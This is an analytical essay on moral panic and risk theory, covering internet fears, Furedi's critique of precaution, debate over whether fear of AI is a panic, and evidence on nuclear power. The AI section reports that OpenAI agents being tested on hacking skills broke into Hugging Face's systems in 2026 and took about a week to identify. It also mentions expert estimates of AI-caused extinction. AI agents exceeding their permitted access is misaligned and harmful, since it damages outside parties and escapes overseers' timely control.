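Cavanagh's findings on who raised the alarm also mix the two patterns, in a particular order. Journalists were often the first to raise it. An early *Telegraph* feature, "An electronic sink of depravity", used the publicity that the American politician Newt Gingrich had brought to the internet by promising a brave new world. From 1995 to early 1997, government spokesmen and the police supplied much of the news, and arrests for new internet crimes kept the story going. This is close to the British model of a panic. Then pressure groups became more prominent. In the summer of 2000 the *News of the World*, a tabloid, campaigned to name paedophiles, and groups formed to demand a law that would make the police disclose where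 convicted offenders lived. The press now often portrayed the officials who had first defined the problem as deluded or incompetent.

Cavanagh takes this to show both dynamics at work in one episode. It would also fit a weaker conclusion that preserves Ungar's distinction, in which a fear can begin as a moral panic and become a dispute about risk once the authorities' remedies disappoint people. Choosing between these readings requires evidence on whether both patterns were present in the same months. Her material on blame suggests they were, but her material on claims-makers does not.

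Her third finding concerns knowledge, where Ungar contrasts disputed facts with familiar wrongs. Cavanagh found bishops and children's charities speaking alongside programmers, internet companies and social scientists. The moral authorities answered technical questions, and the technicians answered moral ones. Newspapers also used statistics to frighten. In 2003 the *Independent* reported that one in five children aged nine to sixteen had used a chatroom and that one in ten had met someone in person after an online encounter. These figures resemble a risk assessment but don't show who the children met, so a fourteen-year-old who met another fourteen-year-old from the next town counts towards the total.

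Finally, on disproportion, Cavanagh disputes the idea that in a panic the press exaggerates real events, whereas risks lie in the future. The press constantly described the internet's effects as about to happen. The *Guardian* headline "Internet 'creating computer junkies'" (1997) suggested a nation of addicts that nobody had yet detected, and readers whose own use of the internet was dull could suppose that the real internet was still to come. But panics contain many predictions too. Cohen noted that campaigners who forecast worse trouble can keep the public's support without admitting that their own measures have failed. Cavanagh concludes that in practice the two kinds of prediction are almost impossible to tell apart.

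Predictions differ in how soon anyone can check them. A newspaper's forecast of riots on the next bank holiday could be checked within a few months, whereas a forecast of what the internet would do to marriage might take a generation to check. Cavanagh shows that looking to the future does not distinguish risks from panics, but she does not show that all predictions are equally easy to test, and Ungar's case depends on the ones that are harder to test.

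### Panic and risk as frames

Cavanagh concludes that neither moral panic nor risk can replace the other, because they are frames that people apply to the same anxiety. A frame signals to an audience what kind of message it is receiving. She distinguishes a moralistic frame from a technocratic one, in which a single technical change upsets a delicate balance and causes the harm by itself. For example, when a court convicted a man of strangling a woman and it emerged that he owned a large collection of violent pornographic images, the *Daily Mail* ran the headline "Killed by the Internet". The newspaper could as easily have blamed the killer's depravity, since the facts supported either story.

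She thinks technocratic frames spread further than moralistic ones. An alarm about a mass medium crosses borders easily because that same medium spreads it. She also suggests that the distinction between panic and risk may reflect a difference between two schools of sociologists more than one between two kinds of event.

Her evidence does not fully support these conclusions. She gives no count of articles and no rules for classifying them, and several of the cuttings date from 2002 to 2004, after her period ends. More seriously, she chose a favourable case. Child abuse was a crime with an obvious villain long before the internet, which was a new place to commit it. Ungar was writing about hazards such as nuclear power, where the danger comes from the technology itself. The fear of internet addiction would have been a harder test because it had no obvious folk devil, but she discusses it only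 under the heading of disproportion.

Frames also depend on the events. An editor who wants a moral story about a corroded pipe that three companies had inspected will struggle to find a villain. Cavanagh can explain why the same murder could produce two different headlines, but not why it is so much easier to find a villain for some hazards than for others. Her subject is also what newspapers printed. She defends this by arguing that fears can take public form only through the media, which policymakers treat as public opinion. That argument was stronger in 2000 than it is now, because digital platforms have changed how panics arise and spread, as *Social media and moral panics* argues.

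### What convergence predicts for a technology

Hier and Cavanagh hold slightly different views, but together they make predictions that differ from Ungar's. Fear of a technology should produce folk devils as well as blame for institutions, and the folk devils will tend to be irresponsible users, such as reckless drivers or negligent parents. The same people should make both moral and statistical arguments. Short bursts of hostility should also recur within a longer period of concern, each after someone conspicuously fails to act responsibly.

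The last prediction makes the thesis hard to refute by looking at duration, because a fear that disappears in six months counts as a panic and one that lasts forty years counts as a period of regulation with panics inside it. Hier's claim that panics will become more frequent is also difficult to check, because the popularity of the phrase is a poor guide to how often panics occur. Hunt found that a press database listed 11 uses of "moral panic" in British national newspapers for 1989 and 89 for 1993, but the increase mostly shows that journalists had learned the term.

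A better test of the convergence thesis is to look at whom people blame. The thesis would be weaker if a technology provoked intense fear for many years without the public turning on an identifiable group, or if its opponents wanted the machines redesigned or shut down but had no interest in punishing or reforming anyone. It would also be weaker if folk devils appeared only where the technology was a new way to commit an old crime.

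Blame alone should not count as support for Hier's view. People who accuse a company of neglecting its valves are making a moral judgement, and if that were enough, every complaint about safety would confirm the view. A supporting case must also involve hostility to a category of people and claims about them that go beyond the evidence.

As with the two opponents of smoking, evidence about safety can help test whether critics of a technology object to its danger or object on moral grounds. If good evidence that the technology is safe calms them, their objection was mainly to the danger. If they carry on regardless, it was probably moral, but this inference is less secure, because people who have learned from earlier accidents to distrust experts may reject the new evidence even if they care only about the danger.

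## The view that risk awareness is itself the overreaction

The British sociologist Frank Furedi argues that the public is simply too frightened. Ungar and Hier disagree about the form that public fear takes, but neither makes this claim. In *Culture of Fear* (2002, first published in 1997), Furedi observes that people in western countries have less experience of pain, disease and death than earlier generations had, yet fear plays a growing part in their lives. He concludes that the fear needs explaining more than the dangers do.

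### One structure for many fears

Furedi first asked why society was always panicking about some food, drug or technical process. He came to think that these panics had the same structure as fears about other people, such as the stranger who might abduct a child. In each case, people treat a rare or hypothetical danger as an ordinary risk of daily life and change their behaviour to avoid it. If he is right, Ungar's contrast between fear of muggers and fear of reactors is superficial, because people are anxious first and then attach that anxiety to whatever danger is in the news.

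He gives two reasons for the anxiety. One is a loss of faith in human agency, which he illustrates with the phrase "at risk". People used to take risks, weighing a possible gain against a possible loss, and could call a risk a good one. Experts now tell people that they are at risk because of their weight, their parents' background or the power station near their home. The danger seems to exist whatever anyone decides, so the only sensible response is to avoid it.

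The other reason is that people no longer agree about right and wrong. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books makes this argument. People once learned from religion and philosophy what to fear and which virtues, such as courage and prudence, would help them face it. When people disagree about marriage, patriotism and sex, their society cannot offer such guidance, so it turns to risk management, whose core value is safety. Risk then becomes a substitute for morality. People who would hesitate to call a mother wicked will say she feeds her children junk food, and mean much the same thing. Hunt also noticed this change of vocabulary, but Furedi deplores it, because he thinks most risk-taking is creative and a morality of safety condemns it.

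Beck would agree that anxiety about risk is general and lasting, but he attributes it to new dangers, while Furedi attributes it to lost confidence. Furedi particularly criticizes Beck's claim that danger now comes from knowledge, which he thinks amounts to preferring ignorance. That seems unfair, because a person can believe that knowledge creates dangers and still want more of it. For example, chemists invented the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and other chemists discovered the damage.

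Some of Furedi's evidence is weak. He reports that British newspapers used the phrase "at risk" 2,037 times in 1994 and 18,003 times in 2000, but changes in the database he searched probably explain some of that ninefold increase. Even spiked's *The only thing we have to fear is the ‘culture of fear’*, which makes much the same case, concedes that nobody can tell whether people are more afraid than they used to be. Furedi's examples of misdirected fear are better. After the Paddington rail crash in London in 1999, thousands of commuters started driving to work, which was far more dangerous than taking the train.

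Two health scares that Furedi discusses show the limits of his theory. The first was the claim, in a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield on 12 children, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella could cause autism. A Finnish study of about 1.8 million people found no link, but many British parents still refused the vaccine. Furedi rightly called this a panic, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. The second was the claim that long flights cause blood clots, which he dismissed as speculation. Newspapers had exaggerated the danger, but it was real. In 2007 researchers for the World Health Organization reported that journeys of four hours or more roughly double the risk of a clot, although only about one such traveller in 6,000 develops one.

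Both scares fit the pattern Furedi describes, with thin early evidence, alarming headlines and a public that distrusted reassurance. He could not have told from this pattern which of the two dangers was real, because a culture that is too quick to fear will still sometimes fear real dangers.

Furedi quotes a mother who explained her doubts about the vaccine by asking who could blame anybody for not believing the government after BSE. He treats her remark as a symptom of a suspicious culture. But ministers' assurances that beef was safe had proved wrong, so her distrust was reasonable, even though it led her to doubt a safe vaccine.

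### Reasoning from what is possible

In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), Furedi traces these fears to a habit of reasoning from what is merely possible instead of what is probable. People who reason from probabilities ask how likely a harm is and what it would take to reduce it, while people who reason from possibilities ask what could go wrong. Since almost anything could, the answer is always alarming, and people slide from thinking that a disaster can happen to expecting it. The American sociologist Lee Clarke defends reasoning from possibilities. He thinks that people ought to imagine the worst about dangers such as nuclear accidents and global warming, and that probabilities make these dangers look safer than they are.

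Furedi's best argument against Clarke is that the number of theoretical risks is infinite. Governments can't guard against all of them, so they need a way to choose, and the mere fact that something could happen doesn't provide one.

Furedi also objects that possibilistic reasoning makes ignorance a reason to act. When a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, in February 2002 for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he replied that absence of evidence was not evidence of absence. Greenpeace has used almost the same words about environmental damage. Furedi cites the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern, who regards the invasion of Iraq as a precaution that made the world more dangerous.

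Following Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener, Furedi compares President Bush's warnings about Iraq to a remark by the European environment commissioner Margot Wallström that people who smell smoke do not wait until the house is burning down. But smoke is evidence of fire. A known mechanism, a near miss or a similar accident elsewhere can also be evidence of a danger, even when no one has measured how often it occurs. Furedi tends to treat any danger without a calculable probability as if there were no evidence for it. He also says little about improbable but large dangers, though a government that prepares for an unlikely but deadly epidemic is reasoning from probability too.

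Furedi's longest example is the Y2K problem. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30 per cent of companies worldwide would suffer a critical software failure, and the firms raising the alarm were often selling the repairs. Countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less, also had little trouble. This supports Furedi, although they may have benefited from repairs that software suppliers made elsewhere. He does not deny that there was a technical problem, but complains that preachers, consultants and officials presented it as a threat to civilization, which is true whether or not the repairs were necessary.

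### The precautionary principle

Furedi thinks the precautionary principle gives this kind of reasoning official status. In the best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) explains that the principle was meant for cases where uncertainty rules out a full comparison of costs and benefits, and that the European Union has extended it from the environment to public health and consumer safety. Stronger versions reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe.

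In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky opposed rules that permit no trial of a new technology without a guarantee against error. Nobody can prove in advance that a technology is safe, he argued, because people mostly learn about its dangers by using it. Such rules therefore prevent the learning that makes later trials safer, and they leave in place the dangers that the new technology would have removed. Wildavsky preferred resilience, meaning general resources such as wealth, knowledge and hospitals that help a society recover from harms nobody predicted. Money that a government spends on preventing one imagined disaster can't be used to recover from a different one.

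In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, and traced the failures to fatigue. Manufacturers used this finding to design later airliners. If the makers of the first jets had been asked to prove that their planes would never crash, everyone would have kept flying in older aircraft that also crashed.

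Writing about nuclear power in 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin had already stated the main objection, that trial and error is a sensible policy only if errors are likely to be small and people can recognize and correct them promptly. The Comet met these conditions reasonably well, but a technology does not if its first serious failure could kill millions of people or its harm takes thirty years to appear. Wildavsky's argument is strong for the large majority of inventions, but it does not justify a trial whose failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

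The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thinks the strong precautionary principle is paralysing because every option carries risks. Suppose a city chlorinates its drinking water. Chlorine reacts with matter in the water to form compounds that some studies link to cancer, and the city cannot prove that they are harmless, so under the principle it must stop. But untreated water may carry typhoid, and the city cannot prove that stopping is harmless either, so it must also continue. To decide, the city has to ask how many people each choice is likely to harm. If chlorination would cause two cancer deaths a year and stopping would cause forty deaths from typhoid, the city should keep the chlorine and look for a better disinfectant.

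Sunstein explains that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They notice a new chemical more readily than an old disease, and the losses from a change more readily than the gains. A campaigner who cites the principle against a new drug is usually not thinking about the patients who will die waiting for it.

His argument is decisive against the strong version. It has much less force against the Rio version, which says only that uncertainty is not an excuse for doing nothing, and mentions cost. *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019), a brief that covers the European Commission's guidance, adds that officials should invoke the principle only when a risk is plausible, and should revise or abolish the measures as new data arrive. This also answers Furedi, since a plausible risk is more than a mere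 possibility. But practice can fall short of the guidance. An opinion piece, *With European risk management at a crossroads, can reason prevail?*, criticizes a 2009 European law that removes pesticides from sale for their hazardous properties without considering people's likely exposure. If this is accurate, the law treats substances that could cause harm as if they were likely to.

Sunstein himself makes an exception for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. He thinks it can then be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, provided that regulators also count the precaution's costs and any new risks it creates.

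The critics also assume that false alarms are common. Hooker's comparison of health scares with their outcomes supports them, with the reservations already noted, but the European Environment Agency has collected cases where officials ignored early warnings. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last forms of asbestos until 1999. In the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms said to have led to unnecessary regulation. They judged only four to be genuine, including the swine flu programme of 1976, and classed many others as real risks or as still undecided. The agency advocates precaution, so its count may be generous, but it suggests that critics have called some warnings false too early.

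### The charge that fear of AI is a panic

In 2002, Furedi cited the philosopher John Leslie's list of ways humanity might become extinct, which included "disasters associated with computers", as an example of inflated danger. Lewis (2023), in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, applies an argument much like Furedi's to the worry that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Lewis attributes this fear to elites and says it "betrays a degraded view of humanity". Malik (2024), in *fear of democracy as fear of technology*, also connects the fear with elites, and with older worries about whether ordinary people can be trusted with power.

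The most influential version came from the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), he called the reaction to AI a full-blown moral panic. He granted that a moral panic may start from a legitimate concern, but said it inflates that concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. He argued that AI is a program that people build and control, with no evolved drive to survive or dominate. He complained that those who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis, only the claim that nobody can prove it won't happen. He also divided them into sincere believers and opportunists who would profit from regulation that kept out competitors.

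Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, use "technopanic" for intense public, political and academic reactions to new technologies, and document what they consider extreme rhetoric about AI. American officials soon adopted similar language. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic in a post on X of trying to capture regulators by fear-mongering. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and several company leaders called for slower development. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the reaction was "becoming a panic" and that politicians had an incentive to amplify it before an election. President Trump called the executives' requests for regulation a "hoax", according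 to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes how personal Trump made the dispute.

These critics use "panic" in its popular sense of excessive fear, and do not try to show that the public has turned on a folk devil. Their explanation also differs from Furedi's. He thinks scares succeed because the public is already anxious, and he said health officials were wrong to blame the vaccine scare on Wakefield alone. Sacks blames campaigners, the media and the companies' motives, so he would expect the fear to subside once people saw through them.

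A common argument for dismissing the fear is that earlier alarms proved false. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine scares, about writing, the printing press, bicycles, the telegraph, cameras, radio, television, video games and the internet. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* places AI at the end of a series of mistaken predictions, such as the famines expected in the 1960s. Such lists show that people often fear new things needlessly, which is a reason to check claims of danger. But a list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, and Dossier's leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the warnings were right. Most of its nine scares concerned memory, morals or family life, so they are a fair comparison for the worry that chatbots will make students lazy, but a poor one for the worry that people will lose control of a powerful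 machine.

Other critics think the fear serves the industry. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that AI companies have set the terms of the debate, so that interviewers accept alarming estimates from insiders without asking how they reached them. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* argues that apocalyptic scenarios draw attention from the harms AI already causes, which governments know how to reduce. Both arguments could be right and the danger still real. By contrast, 444's *Mesterséges intelligencia és a modernitás irracionalitása* (2026), an essay on a Hungarian news site, argues that insiders' warnings deserve attention because people who profit from a technology rarely advertise its worst consequences. Even TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, which predicts that people will look back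 on a "Great AI Panic", admits that alarm from a technology's own builders is new.

The motives of the people who give warnings probably can't show whether concern is an overreaction, since a company's warning may be honest, an advertisement for the power of its product, or both. Events are better evidence. According to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside* reproduces a post in which Sacks disputes that METR is independent of Anthropic, but OpenAI itself has attributed the attack to its agents.

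After that, nobody can reasonably say that the fear of AI agents exceeding their limits and harming outsiders rests on mere possibility, because it has happened. The question is how often it will happen and how badly. Andreessen's claim that people control these systems was also too confident. But the break-in does not show that AI will probably kill everyone. That would also require, for example, systems far more capable than those of 2026 and a failure that people cannot contain, and the critics are right to ask for evidence for each. Some warnings do give probabilities. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance that superintelligent AI, once built, would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century at 5 per cent. Such estimates are not possibilistic in Furedi's sense, but they rest on judgement, and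 no record of past cases can confirm them.

Wildavsky's supporters could cite the accident as evidence for their view. It was small compared with the feared catastrophe, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards, which is how trial and error should work. Goodin's second condition is more of a problem for them. By OpenAI's account, the company took about a week after the attack to find that its own agents were probably responsible. That delay was tolerable in this case, but might not be with a system that could do more damage in a week. Learning from small errors is a good policy as long as the errors remain small, and existential concern about AI is largely doubt that they will.

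Sunstein's argument still applies to whatever governments do about the danger. A pause in development would delay any medical or economic benefits, and *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and keep them. Sacks adds that if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would "race ahead". Advocates of a pause have to answer these objections. But Sacks is also predicting a future harm that nobody can measure, and if he wants evidence from people who fear AI, he should provide some for his own prediction.

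## Nuclear power: was the fear excessive?

Ungar's argument about proportion depended on the lack of a record of harm, but nuclear power, one of his own examples, now has one. Power reactors have run since the 1950s, for about 20,000 reactor-years in total (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They have had three major accidents, as well as a few smaller fuel melts that were mostly in early designs. If hindsight can ever settle whether people were too afraid of a technology, it should be able to here.

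### From fallout to phase-out

People feared radiation before they feared reactors. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk until the main nuclear powers agreed in 1963 to stop testing bombs above ground. Reactors were popular at first, and the American government advertised them heavily. *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (Freudenburg and Pastor, 1992) reports that nearly five million people saw the US Atomic Energy Commission's exhibits and demonstrations in 1967.

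American support for nuclear power fell sharply after March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and there was no recorded harm to anyone. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 had no such building, and its fallout spread over much of Europe. *Environmental Risk Narratives in Historical Perspective* (Burgess, 2019) collects British headlines, including the *Daily Mail*'s "2000 dead in atom horror". The Soviet government had released very little information, so the newspapers were guessing. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in March 2011, a tsunami flooded the generators that powered the cooling pumps, and three cores melted.

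Three Mile Island only partly explains why American plans for many more nuclear plants ended, though it is usually given as the cause, as in the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes*. Utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and construction costs were rising. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

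The effect of fear is clearer in Germany. A centre-left government agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last three in April 2023. Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident and has restarted only some of them.

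### Deaths from reactors and deaths from coal

People who argue that the fear was excessive usually compare deaths per unit of electricity. In a well-known 2007 paper in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year, so by these estimates a coal plant with the same output would kill about 200 people a year.

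Those figures describe ordinary operation, and the public was afraid of accidents. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments whose 2005 findings Burgess summarizes, attributed fewer than 50 deaths to the accident by then and thought that up to 4,000 more might follow. The 4,000 covers only the most heavily exposed groups, and estimates for the whole of Europe run higher. But reactors have generated about 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s, so even large corrections do little to the comparison:

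- With 4,000 deaths from Chernobyl and 1,600 from the evacuation at Fukushima, the accidents add about 0.06 deaths per terawatt-hour.
- Burgess also mentions a claim, which he considers conspiratorial, that Chernobyl killed almost a million people. If it were true, the accident would add about 10 deaths per terawatt-hour, still less than half the figure for coal.

The coal figure is uncertain too. Markandya and Wilkinson's range ran from about 6 to 98 deaths, and newer plants with better filters kill fewer people. Epidemiologists can't identify individual victims, so they infer the number by comparing death rates in more and less polluted places. Estimates of future cancers from Chernobyl rely on similar inferences, so anyone who rejects the method for coal should also reject it for radiation. The World Health Organization, cited by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), attributes three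 million deaths a year to outdoor air pollution and to particles that come mainly from burning coal or biomass.

At Fukushima, the response seems to have killed more people than the radiation did. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation reported in 2021 that it knew of no direct harm to residents' health from radiation and did not expect a detectable rise in cancer later. Doctors have found more thyroid abnormalities in the region's children, but Burgess attributes this to mass screening, which finds small growths that would normally go unnoticed. He cites an estimate that about 1,600 people died because of the evacuation and the stress that followed, including from suicide and alcoholism.

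Deaths from the evacuation should be compared with the deaths that would have occurred if people had stayed, because the evacuation also kept them away from radiation. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson, an American engineer known for opposing nuclear power, estimated in 2012 that the evacuation prevented at most about 245 deaths, so it probably caused more deaths than it prevented. The officials who ordered it could not have known that. In the first weeks, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people might have had to leave an area that included Tokyo, and it was partly luck that the wind carried most of the fallout out to sea. It is harder to justify keeping people away for years from places where the measured doses were low.

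### What the shutdowns cost

Economists have also estimated the cost of closing working reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how the German system would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and they put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues estimated about $12 billion, so the result is sensitive to the method. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000 premature deaths, but WePlanet is a campaign group, and it calculated the figure from the extra coal burned and standard health factors.

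Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is one in about 6,700. At that rate, the roughly ten reactors closed in the period they studied would have an accident about once in 670 years. For the closures to be worth their cost of €3–8 billion a year, the accident would have to cost between €2 trillion and €5 trillion. The Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima was about €180 billion. An accident in Germany might be worse because the country is densely populated, but it would have to cost more than ten times as much.

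In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Health Economics*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found a different way that closing nuclear plants led to deaths in Japan. Replacing nuclear power with imported fossil fuel made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimate that these deaths outnumbered those from the Fukushima accident itself.

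Defenders of the phase-out can rightly reply that the deaths came from Germany's energy policy as a whole, since the country could have closed its coal plants first. But that does little to justify the government's decision to close the nuclear plants before the coal plants.

### How often reactors melt

The evidence on accident frequency gives more support to the people who were afraid. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first well-known attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to its summary, Americans were less likely to be killed by a nuclear plant than by a falling meteorite.

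In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of that summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, when American reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt by then was about one in 40. Freudenburg and Pastor also cite a later comparison of the study's detailed figures with operating experience. Every actual value fell outside the study's 90 per cent confidence bands, which should have contained about nine in ten of them.

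Americans who concluded in 1979 that the experts were overconfident were therefore right. It is less clear whether the headline estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was badly wrong. American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years without another melt. If the estimate was correct, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 22 per cent, so a single melt is not very surprising. But the record is also consistent with a much higher rate. If the true rate had been one in 1,250, sixteen times the estimate, the chance of no more than one melt would still have been about 9 per cent.

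The world record fits the estimate less well. In 20,000 reactor-years it predicts one accident, and there have been three. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent. Counting the five melted cores separately lowers the chance to less than one in 200, but the melts were not independent, because the same wave disabled all three reactors at Fukushima. Chernobyl may not be a fair test either, since the estimate came from an analysis of two American plants and Chernobyl's reactor was very different. After seventy years, the data are still too thin to fix the rate of core melts to within a factor of ten. This seriously limits what we can conclude in hindsight, and most technologies that people fear have shorter records than nuclear power.

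### Precautions that hide their own success

Public fear may partly explain the low number of deaths. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required better operator training, clearer control-room instruments and emergency plans for the surrounding area, and the industry set up its own inspectorate. If these measures prevented another accident, nobody can identify it. As with the Y2K repairs, critics can cite the lack of harm as proof that the precautions were unnecessary.

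This argument needs evidence, because supporters of any pointless rule could make it. We can test it by looking at places where people didn't take the precaution. Chernobyl, for example, lacked the full containment building that Three Mile Island had. Two plants on the Japanese coast allow a closer comparison. Onagawa was nearer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and waves of roughly similar height hit both plants. But Onagawa's builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea, at the insistence of an engineer who worried about tsunamis, and it shut down safely. Fukushima Daiichi's reactors stood only about 10 metres above the sea. In 2008 the company's own staff had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but its managers had not acted on the warning.

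So fear of an unlikely event prevented a disaster at Onagawa. But the fear was an engineer's, and it's less clear how much credit the wider public deserves for making reactors safer. Regulators and their scientific advisers insisted on containment buildings in the 1950s and 1960s, when most Americans liked nuclear power. Public alarm probably contributed more to later reforms. Safety rules also make reactors more expensive, and when a utility gives up on a reactor and burns coal instead, the resulting deaths are as hard to see as the lives the rules save.

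### Why reactors frighten people more than coal

The American psychologist Paul Slovic studied the gap between such figures and people's feelings. In the late 1970s he, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as whether exposure was voluntary. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, to identify the two most important factors. One is dread, which is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and capable of killing many at once. The other is how unknown the hazard is, meaning how new and unfamiliar it seems to the public and to science. Nuclear power scored high on both.

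Two groups of lay people, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic group) and students, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while a panel of experts ranked it twentieth. The lay people understood that nuclear power kills few people in ordinary operation, and gave it one of the lowest death tolls on the list for an average year. They ranked it first because they expected a disastrous year to kill enormous numbers of people.

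Some dread may be a reasonable judgement about things a death count leaves out, though psychologists often treat dread as a bias. The engineer Chauncey Starr observed in 1969 that people object less to a risk they choose, such as smoking, than to an equal risk that others impose on them. Someone who knows exactly how many people smoking kills can still think it worse to be put in danger by a power company.

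Dread may also affect how news spreads. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) arranged 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, about nuclear energy in half the chains and food additives in the other half. That person wrote a message for the second, who wrote one for the third, and so on. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person in both branches read the fifth person's message, but in only one branch did they also see the original articles.

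The messages became more negative as people passed them along. Overall, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent of those about food additives. Showing people the balanced articles again made their messages more accurate, with 20 per cent of statements distorted instead of 61 per cent, but not significantly less negative.

Jagiello and Hills also say that messages about nuclear power, the dreaded topic, grew negative faster than those about food. Their evidence for this is weak. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains and not along the food chains, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends. The articles were balanced only in that they had equal numbers of good and bad statements. If one reader warns another about contaminated groundwater and leaves out the plant's tax payments, the message has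 drifted from its source but is not necessarily less useful.

Still, the result helps to explain why reassurance after an accident works so badly. Burgess gives the example of Shunichi Yamashita, a radiation scientist who advised the authorities after Fukushima. He told residents that their exposure was low and that smiling and relaxing would help them cope. People accused him of deceiving them, and in 2013 he had to resign as head of the health survey. Burgess blames a popular story of nuclear catastrophe for much of the depression and ill health that followed Fukushima and Chernobyl. He may be partly right, but the evacuees had also lost their homes and work, which could itself make people ill.

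### Support in 2025 and 2026

Americans have become more supportive of nuclear power. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 59 per cent favoured building more plants, up 16 points from 2020. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a record 46 per cent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. More people still opposed a plant in their own area than favoured one, by 53 to 45 per cent, but that 8-point gap was smaller than the gaps of 13 to 29 points in Gallup's polls from 2001 to 2007. Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) reports 77 per cent in favour of nuclear power, but the survey allowed no neutral answer and was partly intended to find ways of strengthening support.

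Many people credit the power demands of AI data centres for nuclear power's revival. In September 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island announced that it would reopen it to supply Microsoft. But data centres are unpopular. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 per cent opposed having one nearby, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear plant. Still, people who worry about energy are more likely to support nuclear power. Bisconti found that 44 per cent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else.

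But data centres seem to have come too late to have started the change, since Pew's figures were already rising from 2020. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), the share of Democrats who want the government to encourage nuclear power is six points higher than in 2022, and all of that increase came by 2023. Demand from data centres may have reinforced the trend, though none of these polls separates its effect from those of energy prices, climate change and fading memories of Fukushima.

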